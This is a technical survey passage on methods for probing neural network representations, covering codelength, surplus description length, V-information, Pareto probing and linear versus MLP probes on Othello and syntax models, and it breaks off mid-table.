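The trained layer has the shortest code on every task, but the benefit of training varies. Relative to the word layer, the random layer saves about a tenth as many bits as the trained layer on phrase types and semantic roles, but 62% as many on parts of speech and 68% as many on grammatical relations. Voita and Titov write that the random model gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This holds for their compression ratios (the uniform codelength divided by the actual one), but not for the number of bits saved.

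On coreference, a probe trained on the random layer is 0.8 points more accurate than one trained on the word layer, but its code is longer because its slower learning adds more to the code length than its better final predictions remove.

Counting errors instead of correct answers also makes the effect of training clearer. On parts of speech, the probe on the random layer makes nearly twice as many errors as the probe on the trained layer (4.3% against 2.2%), while its code is 53% longer. Codelength's main advantage is that it also measures how fast the probe learns.

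### Choosing a target instead of a dataset size

Whitney and colleagues object that codelength still depends on the size of the dataset. In their ELMo experiment, the word layer had the shortest code of the three layers when the dataset had 461 labels, but the longest when it had 474,838. If some uncertainty about the labels always remains, the codelength also grows without limit as the dataset grows, because each new label takes additional bits to send.

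They illustrate the problem by comparing two representations for the parity task. One is the raw string of bits, and the other is a single bit that gives the right answer, say, 90% of the time. The single bit is useful immediately, but more training data doesn't improve its predictions. The raw string is useless until a suitable learner has seen enough examples to work out the rule and predict perfectly. Both accuracy and codelength therefore rank the single bit higher on small datasets and the raw string higher on large ones.

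Whitney and colleagues therefore choose a loss *ε* that counts as solving the task, and measure what it takes to reach it. Their simpler measure, *ε* sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels with which the probe's expected loss is at most *ε*. The other, surplus description length, adds up the loss above *ε* at every training size:

SDL = Σ max(0, *L*(*n*) − *ε*), with *n* running from 1 to infinity.

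In the earlier example, suppose *ε* is 0.5 bits and the loss stays below *ε* once it gets there. A needs 200 labels to reach this target and has a surplus of 150 + 50 = 200 bits. B needs 400 labels and has a surplus of 150 + 130 + 140 = 420 bits. More data would not change these results. If the data run out before a probe reaches the target, both measures are only lower bounds.

With a target loss of 0.1 for part-of-speech tagging, the first LSTM layer needed 237,967 labels and the second needed 474,838, while the word layer never reached the target. No layer reached it with 461 labels, so with that little data the method would have given "more than 461" for all three layers and could not have ranked them.

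Whitney and colleagues found the same problem with images of handwritten digits. They compared three representations, and an eight-number summary of each image from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) had the lowest loss with 60 labels but the highest with 31,936. Features from a network trained on other images reached the target loss with 3,395 labels, and the raw pixels reached it with 31,936.

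Once the dataset is large enough for a probe to reach the target, adding more data doesn't change these measures, but the choice of target can change how they rank representations. In the parity example, a target of 90% accuracy favours the noisy bit, and a target of 95% favours the raw string. This is still an improvement, because the researcher has to state what counts as success. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target.

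Two later papers also adapt information measures to finite data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) replaces the target with the final model's loss on new data. It multiplies this loss by the number of training labels and subtracts the product from the online codelength. The expected result is zero if every label is an independent coin toss, because nothing in the training data helps predict new labels. It would not be zero on a control task, because memorised tags help predict new labels there.

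*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures information from the viewpoint of an agent with limited background knowledge and data. By this measure, processing a sentence can add information, which avoids the earlier conclusion that a representation never provides more information than the sentence itself.

### How many examples does a comparison need?

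Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, start with a pilot study that compares two probes on a small dataset. If their accuracies differ by Δ, the question is how much training data would make the ranking reliable. Zhu and colleagues use a standard bound on how far a trained probe can be from the best probe of its kind, and require this error to be at most Δ/2, so that the errors of the two probes together can't reverse the ranking. The number of training examples is then

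*n* = 8 ln(2*F*/*δ*)/Δ²,

where *F* is the number of possible probes and *δ* is the probability that the bound fails, which they set to 10⁻⁸. For a linear probe on BERT's 768 activations, they get about 384/Δ². A difference of ten points would require about 38,000 training examples, and a difference of one point about 3.8 million.

The formula contains a counting error. The probe has 769 weights with 2³² possible values each, so there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but Zhu and colleagues count only 2³² × 769. With the correct count, the formula requires about 356 times as much data. In their example with 4,096 activations and 65,536 training examples, the bound on the error in accuracy rises from 0.039 to about 1.67, which is useless because accuracy can't be off by more than 1.

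Their simulations are more helpful. The simulations repeatedly drew test sets of a given size and compared two probes on each set with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. The share of draws with a significant difference is the experiment's statistical power, and researchers usually want at least 0.8.

| Comparison | Task | Difference in accuracy | Test examples needed |
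|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy further trained on scrambled text | Two neighbouring words swapped | 9–15 points | 256 or fewer |
| BERT and averaged GloVe embeddings | Tense | 1–5 points | Between 1,024 and 4,096 |
| Linear and MLP probes on BERT | Two neighbouring words swapped | 1–2 points | More than 16,384, if any number is enough |

The training sets were four times as large as the test sets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the last comparison has probably "collapsed", meaning there is no real difference for more data to reveal. Many probing datasets are much smaller than these, including one in Zhu and colleagues' survey with only 183 examples.

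A large test set can show with high confidence which representation is better when the probe has 1,000 training labels, but the ranking may still reverse with 100,000 because learning curves can cross.

### Few labels and thousands of activations

Probes on large language models are often trained on far fewer labelled examples than the activations have dimensions. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear probe can usually fit any labels in that case, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the property being probed. Accuracy on held-out examples is still informative, but it is unreliable when there are few of them.

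In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) probed Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes/no tasks with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. They compared five kinds of classifier and chose among them by performance on validation data. They also tried probes that used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. These probes used only 16 or 128 of the features, which should reduce overfitting, but adding these probes to the options didn't improve average performance at any training size.

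In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, probes on one Gemma-4 model scored 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5% with three random seeds. Every individual score listed for the study's seven models is a multiple of 1/48 after rounding, which suggests a test set of 48 examples. With so few examples, the standard error of a 60% score is about seven points, so even a score that stays the same across all three seeds, such as one Llama model's 62.5%, is an imprecise estimate of accuracy.

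A few hundred more examples can make scores much steadier, at least on similar data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset to probe whether a model's answers were correct. It scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The standard deviation of AUC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models, but it reached about 0.20 for two models when probes trained on one dataset were tested on another.

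These problems can affect codelength too. Zhu and colleagues found that early blocks of the online code sometimes took more bits than a uniform code, especially when the labels were unbalanced. Their variational probes often gave every input the same label. The stability that Voita and Titov observed on a treebank of almost a million words may therefore not extend to a dataset of a few hundred examples.

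### Learning curves on a current language model

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured learning curves for linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT. The probes were trained on 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models, with eight random draws for most training-set sizes. They had to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction.

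Checkervarty summarises each curve by its half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, the medians were about 7 to 11 for all three. The three labels therefore differed mainly in how well training on one kind of conversation prepared the probe for others. A reply can fail to follow instructions in unrelated ways, such as refusing without justification or relying on the wrong document, and learning to detect one helped less with the rest. A slow learning curve may therefore mean that a label combines several properties, each easy to extract.

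Some of these curves also crossed. When trained on 80 examples that Llama-3.3-70B had written from a general prompt, the instruction probe had an AUC of 0.778, compared with 0.592 for examples by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With 590 examples, the AUC was 0.712 for Llama's examples and 0.789 for DeepSeek's. The encoder and the kind of probe were the same, so only the source of the examples could explain the reversal.

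The Llama curve also fell as the training set grew, although the method Whitney and colleagues use to estimate their measures assumes that more data never makes a probe worse. That assumption is reasonable when the training and test examples come from the same source, but here the probe may have learned patterns in Llama's writing that didn't carry over to the test conversations.

The half-gain sizes understate how many labels the probes used. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking each probe on a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, drawn from the same sources as the test data. A probe trained on 22 examples therefore also depended on hundreds of other labels.

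## Should a probe be as strong as possible?

Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that are bad at memorising, and codelength rises when a probe needs many examples or complex weights. Both methods therefore penalise strong probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is.

### The argument for the strongest probe

The argument has four steps.

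1. Researchers probe a representation *R* to find out how much information it contains about a label *T*. The natural measure of this is the mutual information, I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).
2. Nobody can compute H(*T* | *R*) directly, because nobody knows the true probability of each label given each vector. But a probe's average loss can't be lower than H(*T* | *R*), so it gives a lower bound on the mutual information.
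3. The closer the probe's predictions are to the true probabilities, the tighter the bound.
4. The best-performing probe therefore gives the best estimate, whatever its size.

The bound in the second step takes a few lines to derive. Let *p*(*t* | *r*) be the true probability of a label given a vector, and *q*(*t* | *r*) the probability the probe assigns. The probe's cross-entropy, H*q*(*T* | *R*), is the average of −log₂ *q*(*t* | *r*), which is its usual loss in bits. Each term equals −log₂ *p*(*t* | *r*) plus log₂ [*p*(*t* | *r*)/*q*(*t* | *r*)]. The first part averages to H(*T* | *R*), and the second to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between *p* and *q*, so

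H*q*(*T* | *R*) = H(*T* | *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Therefore

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H*q*(*T* | *R*).

Suppose a word with a certain vector is a noun with probability 0.9 and a verb with probability 0.1. The true uncertainty is 0.47 bits. A probe that gives the two tags probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.80 bits, which overstates the uncertainty by 0.33 bits. A better probe that gives them 0.85 and 0.15 has an average loss of 0.48 bits, which is very close to the true uncertainty.

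Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation. Their conclusion follows from their premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject the first premise, that probing should measure mutual information.

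### Control functions and gain

English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's vectors has a loss of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag, but most of that could come from the identity of the word.

To subtract this part, Pimentel and colleagues define a control function **c**, which strips a vector of everything except its word type and then replaces the word with a static vector. The gain is the information that the stripping removes:

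*G* = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; **c**(*R*)) = H(*T* | **c**(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*).

By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. It equals the conditional mutual information I(*T*; *R* | **c**(*R*)), which is the information about *T* that the full vector adds once the word is known. Researchers can estimate the gain by training one probe on the encoder's vectors and another on the static ones, then subtracting the first probe's loss from the second's. In practice, they don't need to recover the word from the vector, because the word is in the text.

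### Results in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages. Their main control was fastText, which has separately trained static vectors for each language. The two tasks were tagging and naming the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, such as subject or object. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with random settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Losses and gains are in bits.

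| Language | Training words | Tags: fastText loss | Tags: BERT loss | Tags: gain | Relations: fastText loss | Relations: BERT loss | Relations: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
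| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

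BERT beat fastText on tagging in only five of the eleven languages. It beat fastText on grammatical relations in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was about 12% of the label entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that tagging is a poor test because most words aren't very ambiguous.

The 12% figure understates BERT's contribution because it is a share of all the uncertainty about the label, which is 4.48 bits in English. The word alone removes most of that. FastText leaves 1.00 bit, and BERT removes 0.55 bits of it, or more than half.

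### Why some estimated gains are negative

The true gain can't be negative, but six of the estimates for tagging are. Each loss is too high by its own probe's divergence from the true probabilities, so

true gain = estimated gain + KL(BERT probe) − KL(fastText probe).

In Turkish the estimated gain is −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the probe on BERT must be at least 0.13 bits further from its ideal than the probe on fastText. A single loss gives a bound in a known direction, but the difference between two losses can overestimate or underestimate the gain, and nobody can compute how far either probe is from its ideal to correct the error.

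A second control in the same study shows roughly how large these errors are. Pimentel and colleagues also gave each word type a randomly initialized vector and trained it together with the probe, a control they call one-hot. Both controls identify the word, so in theory they contain the same information and BERT's gain over them should be equal. In Turkish, the estimated gain is −0.13 bits over fastText and 0.52 bits over one-hot. The 0.65-bit difference arises entirely because tags are easier to learn from fastText, where a word missing from the treebank still has a vector similar to those of related words.

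### A perfect probe measures the language

Better probes would shrink these errors, but they would also remove what researchers want to know. By Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem, an encoder that gives every word in every sentence a distinct vector preserves all the information in the sentence. With perfect probes, the gain would therefore be

I(*T*; *S*) − I(*T*; *W*) = I(*T*; *S* | *W*),

where *S* is the sentence and *W* the word. The encoder no longer appears in the formula. What remains is how much the rest of the sentence helps to tag a word, which is a fact about English or Turkish.

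The formula for the loss leads to the same conclusion. H(*T* | *R*) equals H(*T* | *S*) for every lossless encoder, so any difference between two such encoders' losses must come from the divergence. According to the argument for strong probes, researchers should minimise this error. If they eliminated it, every lossless encoder would score the same.

Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, writing that perfect probes "cannot tell us anything about the representations". They recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction. They don't try to define ease of extraction, and warn only that it must involve more than counting a probe's layers.

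### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with the same equation, rearranged:

H*q*(*T* | *R*) = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

A low loss can come from high mutual information, meaning the representation is rich, or from a low divergence, which they interpret as the probe having learned the task. The two terms are distinct, but mutual information is the same for all lossless encoders, and the divergence depends on both the probe's ability and how the encoder arranges its information. The equation therefore doesn't separate the encoder's contribution from the probe's.

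Their other claim is that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe. Each compares the loss on the real task with the loss on a control, so each contains an error equal to the difference between two divergences. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the two errors differ only by terms that don't matter for the choice, provided that three conditions hold:

- Both criteria use cross-entropy.
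- The probes have the same settings.
- The randomisation is perfect, so that the control labels are independent of the representation and the control vectors are independent of the real labels.

The original methods don't meet these conditions. Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy, and their random tags depend on the word type, which a probe can learn to recognise from the vector. Pimentel and colleagues' control vectors also preserve the word type, which is a good guide to the real tag. Hewitt and Liang's control therefore measures how hard it is to memorise a random tag for every word type, while Pimentel and colleagues' measures how hard it is to learn real tags from word types alone, so there is no reason for the two divergences to match.

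The experiments provide little support for equivalence either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These values suggest that the rankings don't agree closely. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion were similar, but those were also low, at 0.06 to 0.18. They didn't report the correlation with both criteria measured in cross-entropy, which is the case their proof covers.

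The broad trend was the same on both criteria. Probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear probes, but larger probes didn't reliably improve on them.

### Information that a limited probe can use

The usable information of Xu and colleagues can serve as a definition of ease of extraction. Their predictive family *V* is a set of functions that turn a vector into a probability for each label, such as the set of all linear probes. The family's remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any of its members achieves:

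H*V*(*T* | *R*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*R*](*T*).

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since the minimum may only be approached.) H*V*(*T*) is the same quantity when the functions receive no vector, and the usable information, or *V*-information, is the difference:

I*V*(*R* → *T*) = H*V*(*T*) − H*V*(*T* | *R*).

The family must include functions that ignore their input, such as a linear probe with zero weights, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With linear regression and a fixed error variance, usable information is the variance that the regression explains, or R² times the total variance.

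Suppose a representation consists of two random bits, and the label is whether they differ. The mutual information between the representation and the label is one bit, but the usable information for linear probes is zero, because no linear probe can do better than giving both answers a probability of one half. Now suppose the encoder adds a third number, 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The mutual information is still one bit, but the usable information for linear probes rises from zero to one bit, because the encoder has computed what a linear probe could not.

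Limiting the family also makes estimation easier. Mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate, but Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error in estimating usable information. For linear predictors, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bounds are looser for more flexible families.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied this definition to the dispute in *Conditional probing*. Pimentel and colleagues had seen their own theorem as a reason to doubt that probing makes sense, but Hewitt and colleagues take it as evidence that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

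Their approach separates the choice of a probe family from the search for the best probe within it. The choice of family is a hypothesis about how the encoder stores the property, so researchers should base that choice on reasons outside the experiment. Within the family, they should look for the best function they can find, since the definition requires the lowest possible loss. They can therefore use a linear probe, but they shouldn't deliberately undertrain it.

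Hewitt and colleagues also correct how the gain is calculated by subtraction. Suppose a representation records only the tags that the word leaves open, such as whether *back* is a noun or a verb here. A probe given only this representation would do worse than one given static vectors, because most words aren't ambiguous. The estimated gain would then be negative, even though the representation contains new information. They therefore give one probe both the static vector and the representation, give another only the static vector, and compare the two. On coarse part-of-speech tags, plain subtraction gives a gain of 0.20 bits for ELMo's first LSTM layer and 0.16 for its second. The new method gives 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage therefore arose because word identity is harder to extract from it, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

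One way to justify a probe family is to match it to what the model itself could extract at the point being probed. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) does this to test whether language models that accept audio represent prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, without using it. It measures usable information for linear classifiers because the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for each possible next token, is also linear.

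### Accuracy against complexity

Another answer is to report results for probes of every strength. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) accept that choosing the most accurate probe tells us nothing about the representation, but argue that choosing the simplest one is no better. A very simple probe on a task like tagging can use little except the word's identity, so the best representation for it is one that provides only that identity.

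They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form a frontier. One can compare representations by their frontiers or by the area under each frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume. This area is finite only if one sets a maximum complexity.

Complexity has no agreed definition, and they use four:

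- **Rank:** the number of independent directions in the vector that a linear probe's weight matrix responds to. A probe of rank one uses a single weighted sum.
- **Nuclear norm:** the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which measures its overall size. Adding a multiple of it to the training loss pushes the probe towards low rank.
- **Label-shuffled accuracy:** how well a probe of the same design fits its training data after the labels have been shuffled among all the word tokens.
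- **Fully shuffled accuracy:** the same measure with the words shuffled too, so that the probe can't use the regularities of real sentences to help it memorise.

The last two resemble control tasks, except that a word's label varies between occurrences and the score is accuracy on the training data. They measure how much a probe can memorise, whether or not that helps on new text, and they work for both linear probes and MLPs.

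When complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at tagging at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In all five languages tested, one-hot vectors were best for the simplest probes. This second result may be partly an artefact, because the one-hot vectors were trained along with the probe, while the norm covers only the probe's weight matrix. The vectors could therefore learn the tags without raising the measured complexity. Fixed random vectors identify words just as well, but in English their hypervolume was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for one-hot vectors.

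With MLPs, small probes were about as accurate as large ones, so there was little trade-off between accuracy and complexity to plot. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being too easy. A simple lookup table correctly predicted 72% to 87% of tags and 58% to 68% of grammatical relations. They call for harder tasks and propose dependency parsing, in which the probe must pick each word's parent from the whole sentence. The accompanying table compares the hypervolumes, with label-shuffled accuracy as the measure of complexity.

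| Language | Tags: fastText | Tags: BERT | Relations: fastText | Relations: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

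BERT's lead is larger on parsing than on either of the easier tasks in every language except Marathi. In English, fixed random vectors scored 0.39 on parsing, almost as high as fastText, so training static vectors hardly helps there, while context helps a lot.

Pimentel and Cotterell later disputed the call for harder tasks. They argue that tagging is hard enough if the probe has few examples, so they limit the data instead of the probe and measure information at every training size. With very little data, BERT and similar encoders provided negative information about grammatical relations, meaning that a probe did worse with their vectors than by predicting from label frequencies alone, because it overfitted the large vectors. FastText did not have this problem.

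### Probing without choosing a classifier

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, try to avoid choosing a probe. They point out that one representation may work best with a linear classifier and another with an MLP, and that repeated runs of the same classifier can differ by as much as 8% in accuracy. They aim instead to describe the version space, the set of all classifiers that fit the labelled data. Since listing all of these classifiers is impossible, they study the gaps between points with different labels, which the decision boundary of any such classifier must pass through.

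Their algorithm starts with every labelled example as its own cluster. It then merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster's convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains its points) would overlap a cluster with a different label. It repeats this until no more merges are possible.

If the clustering process ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. On a tagging task with 17 labels, ELMo, both sizes of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa all ended with 17 clusters. The larger RoBERTa ended with 1,487, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of its training examples. A few awkwardly placed points can therefore greatly increase the number of clusters.

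The distances between clusters are more informative. For each of five tasks, Zhou and Srikumar divided the pairs of labels into three groups by distance, and at least 93% of the best classifier's errors came from confusing a pair in the closest group. Training BERT further on a task moved the clusters apart. For tagging, the smallest distance rose from 0.30 to 0.77 and the best accuracy from 93.6% to 95.95%. But these distances are in the units of the activations, so they would also grow if training only made the vectors longer.

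Zhou and Srikumar don't commit to one trained classifier, but they still make assumptions about its form. They use linear programs to check whether clusters overlap, linear classifiers to measure the gaps between them, and straight-line distance to decide which to merge. The clusters also depend on which labelled examples the algorithm receives, just as a probe depends on its training examples.

### Where the two sides stand

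Strong probes are still better for estimating the total information in a representation, because a weak probe will underestimate it. But Pimentel and Cotterell now say that the original analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, where probing isn't fully sensible because nobody would need a pretrained encoder. They still consider it arbitrary to restrict probing to linearly encoded information. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the restriction expresses a hypothesis, which others can test against a different one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) accepts the distinction that came out of this dispute, and treats the amount of information in a representation separately from how easily it can be extracted.

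*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives another reason for small probes. A probe that is more complex than the network under study might learn a function that the network itself could not, so its success would not be evidence that the network can use the information. This argument does not rule out an MLP probe with one or two hidden layers, which is far simpler than a large language model. The paper recommends using many different probes.

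Researchers also cite the argument for strong probes to back claims it doesn't support. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses two-layer MLPs and cites Pimentel and colleagues for the view that differences in performance then reflect the representation rather than the probe's capacity. Their theorem implies nearly the opposite, that a perfect probe would perform equally well on all lossless representations. The study's baselines are better evidence. In English, the probe reached 97.3%, compared with 83.6% for the better of two classifiers that used only weighted word counts. In Arabic, the probe reached 85.7%, which was below the better word-count classifier's 97.4%.

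## What does a simple probe miss?

Limiting a probe's capacity makes it harder for the probe to learn a task on its own, but it also reduces what the probe can find. When a linear probe fails, the encoder may not have computed the property, or it may encode the property in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest such form depends on two features at once. Suppose a representation has two activations. The first, *a*, is 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular, and the second, *b*, does the same for the verb. The probe has to detect agreement errors, which occur when exactly one of the two is plural, a relation called exclusive-or.

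| Sentence | *a* | *b* | Error? | *u* = max(0, *a* + *b*) | *v* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | *u* − 2*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog runs | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog run | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The dogs runs | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The dogs run | 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe computes a score *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and labels a sentence an error if the score is positive. The scores of the two faulty sentences add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, and the scores of the two correct sentences have the same sum. To label all four correctly, the probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or negative, which is impossible because they are equal. On a graph of *a* against *b*, the four sentences are the corners of a square with the errors at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the errors from the correct sentences.

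An MLP needs only two hidden units, *u* and *v* in the table. *v* is active only when both words are plural, and *u* − 2*v* gives the right answer in every row.

The linear probe's failure shows that the encoder does not encode whether the subject and verb agree in number in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The encoder may still encode the number of each word.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's input was only a list of the squares played, without the state of the board. Training reduced how often its top choice for the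 next move was illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across all layers. The untrained network's embeddings are also random.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
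| MLP | 25.4% | 1.7% |

From the linear probes alone, we would have concluded that training taught the network little about the board. The MLP succeeded, but the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this concern. The untrained network provides good evidence against it. On that network, the MLP beat the linear probe by only 1.3 points, so it evidently could not work out the flips from whatever trace of the moves random layers preserve. This baseline doesn't quite rule out the concern, because a trained network might preserve the moves in a form the probe can use more easily, without computing the board.

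Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network and found a linear representation. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In their experiments, a linear probe had an error of 25.0% with Li and colleagues' labels and 0.4% with the new ones. An MLP with Li and colleagues' labels had an error of 1.3%.

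The old labels are an exclusive-or of the new ones and the turn. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so a linear probe can't compute the colour even if it can recover both the owner and the turn. It can still identify empty squares. A probe that identified all of them and assigned disc colours at random would be wrong on about half of the 47% of squares that hold discs. Its error would be about 24%, close to that of the linear probes.

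Changing the labels can therefore reduce the capacity a probe needs. The MLP used its hidden units to combine ownership with whose turn it was, whereas Nanda and colleagues combined them by relabelling the discs before training the probe. Their relabelling doesn't supply the answer, because you can't tell which discs have flipped from whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues' own untrained baseline is less convincing. Its error was at least 63%, worse than always answering "empty", so it was probably faulty. For a better comparison, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that records who placed a disc on each square and when, but omits flips. The table compares their accuracy with that of probes on the trained network.

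| Input and classifier | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of moves, best classifier | 80% | 81% |
| Network's activations, linear probe | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Network's activations, MLP probe | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The linear probe did worse with the old labels than a classifier that used no information about flips, but with the new labels it closed 92% of the gap between that classifier and a perfect score. The MLP's 89.2% is well below what it reached in the earlier studies, which Garg attributes to fewer examples, about 4,700 positions per square. The right labels can therefore reduce the amount of data a probe needs, as well as the capacity.

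The linear code appears in more than one network. *MetaOthello* (2026) found it in transformers trained on variants of the rules and in transformers trained on a mixture of games, though probes did somewhat worse on the mixed-game transformers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier evidence of it in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

A person watching the game would naturally use the labels black and white, but Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting such preconceptions onto a network. They also point out that whether a representation is linear depends on the quantity being considered. If a neuron's activation equals the square of the distance between two objects, it is non-linear in distance but linear in squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

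### A probe for whole syntax trees

A probe's form can limit what it finds, even when it has many weights. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduces a probe designed to test one hypothesis about how an encoder might represent a dependency tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". *Chef* is one edge away from *was*, while *store* is four edges away, although it comes right before *was*.

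The structural probe multiplies each word's vector by a matrix *B* and measures the squared distance between the results:

*d*(*i*, *j*)² = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts *B* to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the numbers of edges, over all pairs of words in each sentence. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of these links that are true edges, ignoring direction.

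Squared distances can represent any tree exactly, given one dimension for each edge. If each edge is a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others, then the four steps from *was* to *store* cover a distance of √4, by Pythagoras's theorem. The squared distance is therefore 4, the number of edges between the two words.

| Representation | True edges recovered |
|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9% |
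| ELMo's word layer | 26.8% |
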